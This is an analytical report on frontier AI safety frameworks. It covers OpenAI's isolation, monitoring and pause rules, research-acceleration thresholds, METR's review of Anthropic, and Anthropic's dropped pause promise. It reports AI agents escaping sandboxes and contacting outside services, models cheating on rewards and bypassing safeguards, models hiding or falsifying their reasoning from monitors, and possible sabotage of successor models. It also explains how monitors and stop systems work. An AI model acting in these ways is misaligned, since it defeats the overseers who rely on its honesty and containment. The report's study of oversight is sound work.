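The main frameworks did apply to some work before release. OpenAI's rules covered the development of models rated Critical, and the security and large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. But a test is not large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's framework used test results to decide which safeguards a model needed. A dangerous model could therefore be tested before the rules for dangerous models applied to it.

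Google DeepMind requires approval for some high-risk internal uses of a model but not for training, and for a model with dangerous hacking ability it requires approval only for release. Meta can apply its Critical rating during development, but only after staff recognise the danger. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, but they are produced only every few months and are not a check that the sandbox is secure before each test.

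Most of these provisions apply only after a developer has concluded that a model is dangerous. They barely cover a model's first days, when nobody knows whether it is dangerous, or models that a developer has wrongly judged to be safe.

Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not shown, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

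### The changes in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then allowed workloads to resume one at a time. By 18 August, it had begun to introduce stricter requirements, which it later described in more detail.

The first change was to isolate each workload. Code written by a model, and other software that a model's output might compromise, now has to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it away from the real one. OpenAI also put two barriers between high-risk work and the internet, so that breaking through one would not be enough. It removed or restricted shared services like the one that had become a message board, and started regularly using its own models to attack the barriers.

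The second change was to monitor training and testing as well as everyday use. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI required this for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. It monitored all of Astra's tool use.

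OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Under the new rule, responders would need a positive reason to let a test continue, whereas the June test went on because they saw no need to stop it. The rule is still fairly slow for software that acts in seconds, because its two limits together allow an hour, which starts only after the system detects something.

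OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the model it covers. The share of a whole training run is smaller than the "fifth of the machine" Constantin describes, because training also uses computing power to update the model. If running the model took up 60% of the total (an invented figure), monitoring would add about 12%. That is still a lot when computing power limits how fast a company can develop models. This overhead gives developers a reason to monitor only the models they consider dangerous, but the July incident involved a model that OpenAI had not thought dangerous enough.

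### Different rules for research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The table is based on the summary in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
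|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work outside those systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors everything they do. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

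OpenAI reported in October that its strongest models, when set to attack the new isolation barriers, found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. These results are a good reason to keep running such tests and not to depend on isolation alone.

A real breach tested the monitoring on 20 September, when an agent learning to search for information exploited a configuration mistake and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eleven days after they had returned to the internet. But 日本時事新聞 reports that stopping the work in September took two and a half hours. If the August rule applied to the September alert, the teams should have paused within 30 minutes unless they could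 show it was a false alarm.

OpenAI has since made stopping faster with Control Room, a system introduced on 9 November that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It operates at the level of the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the most capable research models stop. When the automatic pause does not apply, someone still has to decide to give the instruction, and that decision was the slow part in June and September.

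Internal use raises the risk considerably because the model can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack, and the company's source code and infrastructure. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests how well the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work by staff. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers against hacking and biological weapons to the internal version as to the public one, and requires auto-review by default for staff who use Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's monitors look especially for models that send confidential data out of the company.

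Before release, OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outsiders to test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, it also searches across accounts for patterns of misuse that a single conversation would not reveal.

The review before internal use is the most important addition to the procedure. Under the older rules, a model at the High level in biology needed safeguards against misuse only before release. The new review covers whether a model is ready for internal use, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. Its weakness is that OpenAI makes the decision itself. The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine decisions at each stage, with oversight from the board's safety committee. The group also settles disagreements about whether to disclose an incident, although any employee can propose one for publication.

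### Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

A company that cannot make a model safe enough for the public could keep it for its own use. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this possibility in November 2026, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

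The sources gave two main technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models had also begun to hide their reasoning or to write a misleading version of it for the monitors. Hidden or misleading reasoning would undermine the method that made the July deception easy to find. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

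OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if it lost out by doing so, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

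Neither response, as Mills reports it, denies that staff have these fears. But the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it is hard to judge how widespread or well-founded the fears are.

Keeping a model inside the company reduces misuse, because a few thousand employees are much easier to vet and monitor than the public, and a terrorist without access to the model cannot jailbreak it. The company could still share some benefits by releasing the model's results, or by building narrower products for science and business, which some of Mills's sources favour.

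But keeping a model internal does little about misalignment, and may increase the danger. An internal model works close to the company's source code, its security systems and the research meant to keep later models safe, which is where sabotage would do the most damage. Outsiders would also know less about the model, since one that is never released might never get a system card. If staff cannot contain a model in an isolated test, they should keep it isolated rather than give it access to the company's real systems. The developer should apply the same standard of evidence to internal use as to release.

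## How do frameworks treat AI that speeds up AI research?

Even a model used only inside the company can help build the next one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore each set a research-acceleration threshold, a capability threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI development.

One reason is that testing a model, building safeguards and passing laws all take months or years, and models change more in that time when progress is faster. Anthropic may leave up to six months between risk reports. If the pace of progress doubles, those six months bring as much change as a year used to. Safety margins also cover less time. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer covers about nine months of growth. At double that pace, or a hundredfold a year, it covers less than five.

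The other reason is that a model doing research can affect its successors. Anthropic warns in its policy that models in heavy use inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of the next models and the evidence about their safety. By the time a company reaches the threshold, AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers consider whether a model has tampered with the evidence.

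Companies also want AI that can speed up AI research, whereas skill at making biological weapons is an unwelcome by-product of general scientific knowledge. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that self-improving AI is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz is a critic, but if this reading is right, Anthropic is trying to build the ability that its policy treats as a danger.

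### The current definitions

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework.

| Threshold | Definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to speed up further | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments, tougher internal attacks on safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
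| OpenAI, High | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
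| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Google has used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 (recommended), plus a safety case and approval before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4 (recommended), plus the same safety case and approval |

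OpenAI's example of Critical progress is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the pace doubled, it would take ten weeks. That could cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would fall well short of this part of OpenAI's. Crossing OpenAI's threshold has a much harsher consequence, though, because Anthropic can keep developing models while it works through its list.

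Google DeepMind can use its own rate of progress as evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, because it does not expect any outsider to try much harder at that research than it does itself. It lacks this advantage with weapons, where testers have to worry that a determined attacker will get more out of a model than they did. The drawback is that a company can observe the speedup only after it has happened.

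Google DeepMind justifies strict security by the risk of theft. It recommends less security at the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from how a company builds models into its work, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights.

### Why doubling progress is harder than doubling productivity

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate of progress means seeing as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. It added that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out.

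Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days. The researchers can truthfully report that they code ten times faster, but the project is only 1.8 times faster. In general:

Overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. All the figures in the next table are invented.

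| Share of the work sped up (*p*) | Speed-up of that share (*s*) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 100 times | 1.98 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

If half the work stays as slow as before, even instant coding cannot make the project more than twice as fast. Raising the share of work that AI can help with from 50% to 80% speeds up the project much more than raising the speed-up on that share from 10-fold to 100-fold.

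This is why figures about code are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, but argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

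Faster research speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also comes from using more computing power. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). To achieve that in one year while computing power still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3). That is three years of normal algorithmic progress, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

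Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, takes the calculation further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress has to be two to three times as fast, and that this progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If computing power does not change, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast to sustain a doubling.

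Cotra's model gives faster researchers a larger effect than the formula above does, because it assumes they can compensate for scarce computing power, perhaps by choosing better experiments. If half of every project were unavoidable waiting, no amount of help with the other half could triple the pace. How far AI can accelerate research therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can avoid the wait.

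Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, settling a question that had come up in discussion. The threshold does not count as crossed if AI is contributing a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing because other sources of progress are shrinking. Progress now has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Continued growth also has to be "likely" to bring more acceleration, where the April version required only that it "could".

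The new definition makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. But it makes the threshold harder to reach, and it leaves out models that do much of the research without speeding it up. Those models would still have many chances to sabotage their successors, a danger Anthropic covers under a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

### What the evidence showed in the autumn

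Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. The formula above shows how AI can write most of the code without significantly speeding up progress, since writing code is only part of the work.

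METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) described this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear answers that testers can grade.

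METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

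METR saw the unreleased models' scores and the dates on which most staff could start using them, but did not ask to try the models itself. The dates matter because a model can speed up research months before the public hears of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump in ability when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. The internal models make that explanation much less likely.

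The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices about how to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
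| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the main result. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster by comparison. The published scores alone are enough to conclude that progress has sped up, but not that its pace has doubled.

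The tests are also becoming less informative. METR notes that Anthropic's models increasingly reach the top of the scale. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

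In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is compatible with a much smaller effect on progress. Under the formula above, speeding up 55% of a project twelvefold would make the whole project only twice as fast. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

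Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, but whether it has depends on how one reads the policy. Suppose the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the threshold is double the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI, it is 2.4. METR's range easily includes 2.4, but its central estimate is lower. If the threshold is double the earlier pace, it is 2, and Anthropic would have reached it.

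### The missing evidence

METR was free to choose its methods and reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR was allowed to tell readers that something was missing and whether it mattered, but acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

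Redactions make some of the most important findings hard to assess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. The analysis of whether waiting for experiments will become a limit is redacted, so readers cannot check it. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

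Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is unfortunate because a company whose research has sped up could use the extra capacity to make its models safer, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it does.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the material was commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to speed up. The concern about helping rivals has some force, since spreading methods for faster AI research would increase the danger the threshold is meant to address. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a regulator. Mowshowitz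 praised Anthropic for giving METR so much access, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

METR also complained about Anthropic's August risk report, which METR reviewed alongside its own assessment. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

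METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published statement was literally true but misleading. Anthropic had set its threshold at two, and an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is almost no evidence about whether the real figure is above or below that. METR still did not dispute that the risk was low, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

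### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic changed its position in its prospectus over about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions.

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November, it added that it had missed an acceleration in this way before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
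- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It removed the sentence about not having designated any model.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", or that it was close to replacing all of the company's researchers. This is compatible with the prospectus, because the card covers one model, while the prospectus covers the pace at which Anthropic expects its models to improve. The policy allows the company to declare the threshold met when it "observes or expects" a doubling.

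Letting expectations count makes sense because a test score shows progress only after researchers have done the work and trained the model, so a company that waited for the scores would respond too late. Anthropic had just admitted to missing one acceleration. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Although the announcement is partly an admission, it could also help Anthropic with investors, who may welcome news that a company's research is speeding up.

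Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A warning this important should not appear only in a long legal document for investors.

### What Anthropic has to do next

The most relevant measure Anthropic's policy plans for the threshold is an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic also plans unconventional research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It would study its models' behaviour and internal workings, and train its own testers to find more jailbreaks than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes. At least one independent expert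 would review its reports on these measures.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may lose sight of parts of its research as models do more of it, and that people may find those parts hard to understand or control. Logging the work and reviewing it with AI is well suited to this danger, but people would have to be sure that the AI reviewers had not inherited the same faults.

It is less clear how firmly the announcement binds Anthropic. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. A separate rule gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Both rules depend on a finding about a particular model. Anthropic based its announcement on future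 models and the general pace of progress, so it could argue that neither rule applies yet. It should say whether it thinks either does.

The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither the best-resourced states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could misuse or steal its models. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

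Critics had objected to this kind of condition before the announcement, including the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who feared a race to the bottom. They had also wanted more measurable thresholds. Anthropic's threshold does include a number, a doubling of the normal pace, but Anthropic itself estimates what the normal pace is. The company argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so one company's restraint could leave less careful rivals in the lead.

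Cotra and Mowshowitz are more worried about how little time may be left. Cotra calculates that if each acceleration leads to another, a simple extrapolation of the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. One year of scores is little evidence for such a large conclusion, and Cotra's own point that ideas get harder to find is another reason to doubt it. But a policy has to work even if the extrapolation is right, and a policy without deadlines might fail in that case.

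Google DeepMind's account of its own progress has also changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The October report could still be accurate if AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. In that case, Google DeepMind would not have reached its acceleration threshold, even though its models were already helping to build their successors.

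## Can a promise to pause survive competition?

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its research-acceleration threshold, its policy allowed it to keep developing models. Under the policy it had before February, a very similar finding could have required it to pause. Anthropic removed that requirement because it no longer thought one developer should promise to stop while its competitors continued.

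### The original promise

Anthropic built its first policy, in 2023, around AI Safety Levels. Each level paired a degree of danger with safeguards that the company had to have in place before it went on to more dangerous models. For example, if a new model was likely to reach level 3 before Anthropic had level 3 security, training would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

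Anthropic's levels had described both what a model could do and the safeguards it needed. In October 2024, the company moved the descriptions of what a model could do into separate capability thresholds, leaving the levels to describe only safeguards. A model that could help make biological weapons but was poor at AI research would therefore need the safeguards for biological weapons but not those for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

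Level 3 proved achievable, but level 4 and above were much harder. Anthropic never clearly defined the higher levels. Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally took them to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such strong protection that quickly without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

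### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as level 3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
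| New chemical or biological weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI models | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |

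Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons, but its plan falls far short of the recommendation for new ones because it doesn't promise security that could stop a state. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections, but it gave up the promise to add much stronger ones later.

Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One early goal was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as risk grows. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.

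A promise to delay survives in an appendix, where it depends on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
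| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

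"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the research-acceleration threshold. The two promises to delay cover a race that Anthropic is winning easily and a race in which everyone is careful. They don't cover a close race against less careful companies, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic and probably the one it was in by November. It had close competitors, and after the summer's break-ins it could hardly have had strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. Anthropic could therefore cross its most serious threshold without having to delay anything.

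Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July without changing these conditions. In version 3.1, it clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. Under this wording, Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still have followed the policy.

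The policy also has a rule for going ahead despite high risk across the industry. Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to a danger that other companies would create anyway. If it relies on this argument, its risk report must compare its precautions with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. Requiring their approval makes it harder for executives to use the argument casually.

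### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A single company also cannot achieve some safeguards alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic admitted that it might not be able to meet its own upper safety levels, which was more honest than defining them so loosely that they would be easy to meet.

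Anthropic originally planned to address both difficulties by using evidence that a model had reached a dangerous threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act too. This did not work for biological weapons, because the tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. He argues that a company that paused on such unclear evidence would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a call for a general slowdown is most credible when it comes from the leading company, so a company that had fallen behind would have less influence.

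Karnofsky adds that the promise was already doing harm. Because crossing an upper threshold could have meant a pause, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had done so, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The promise also led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into a few measures to protect model weights, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A runner, for example, will finish a five-kilometre race faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

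Karnofsky is defending his own work, and outsiders cannot check how much pressure there was, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

### The case against

Many readers had thought the promise was unconditional. Karnofsky accepts that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Williams and Freund report that some people now trust the company's commitments less.

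A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic kept its promise while the required safeguards were manageable, then withdrew it as more demanding thresholds approached. Karnofsky almost concedes the point, since he does not believe such a policy will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the promise never constrained Anthropic much, and withdrawing it mainly corrected the false belief that it did.

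That belief probably helped Anthropic, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A company that benefits from a reputation for restraint should expect criticism when it turns out to have promised less than people thought.

Williams and Freund also regret losing the signal that a promise to pause provided. If Anthropic had broken its promise by releasing a model, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a pause would have shown that it took the danger seriously. They doubt that a risk report would cause the same reaction, even if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and justify release anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. In April, Meta did soften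 its rules for its most dangerous models, although there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revision and had an escape clause for competition. This defense is stronger for the later versions than for the first. In 2023, according to Williams and Freund, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version extended it to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Until that footnote appeared, readers had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not be an excuse.

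A company with the right to revise its policy can still make a bad revision. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. But a company can nearly always find a reasonable argument for a change that helps it commercially, so outsiders should ask for more evidence in such cases. Here, the timing is some evidence in Anthropic's favor. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and the company made it before any model had triggered a pause. Waiting until a pause was due would have looked much worse. Williams and Freund, who at first reacted rather negatively, came to prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

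### Testing the arguments with two companies

The two sides disagree mainly about how competitors would respond to a pause. Suppose two companies, Careful and Rival, are each about to build a dangerous model. Careful's model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and Rival's would add 6. Pausing to build safeguards would reduce these figures to 0 and 1. But if Careful pauses alone, Rival takes the lead and can no longer use Careful's safety research, so the risk from Rival's model rises to 10 points.

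The payoff in this table is the total chance of a catastrophe, so lower is better.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful continues | 2 + 6 = 8% | 2 + 1 = 3% |
| Careful pauses | 0 + 10 = 10% | 0 + 1 = 1% |

With these figures, Careful should do whatever Rival does. If Rival is certain to continue, pausing alone raises the risk from 8% to 10%. If Rival will pause too, pausing reduces it from 3% to 1%. This supports Anthropic's preference for a conditional promise, but fairly small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

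| Assumption | Careful continues | Careful pauses | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, with Rival certain to continue | 8% | 10% | Continue |
| Rival becomes no more dangerous, perhaps because Careful is far enough ahead to pause and keep its lead | 8% | 6% | Pause |
| Careful's pause has a 10% chance of making Rival pause | 8% | 9.1% | Continue |
| Careful's pause has a 30% chance of making Rival pause | 8% | 7.3% | Pause |
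| Careful's own model adds 5 points instead of 2 | 11% | 10% | Pause |

If *q* is the chance that Careful's pause makes Rival pause, whether by example or by prompting governments to act, the risk after a pause is:

10 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 10 − 9q

This is below 8% when *q* is more than two-ninths, or about 22%.

Anthropic's argument therefore assumes that its competitors would become considerably more dangerous if it stopped, and that its example would have little influence on them. The second assumption was reasonable in February but became weaker later in the year, when the heads of competing companies also began talking about slowing down.

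The last row of the table is awkward for any company that considers itself careful, because the company may underestimate the danger of its own model. Rival may also consider itself careful. If both companies do this calculation and each treats the other as Rival, both will continue, and the risk will stay at 8% when they could have reduced it to 1%.

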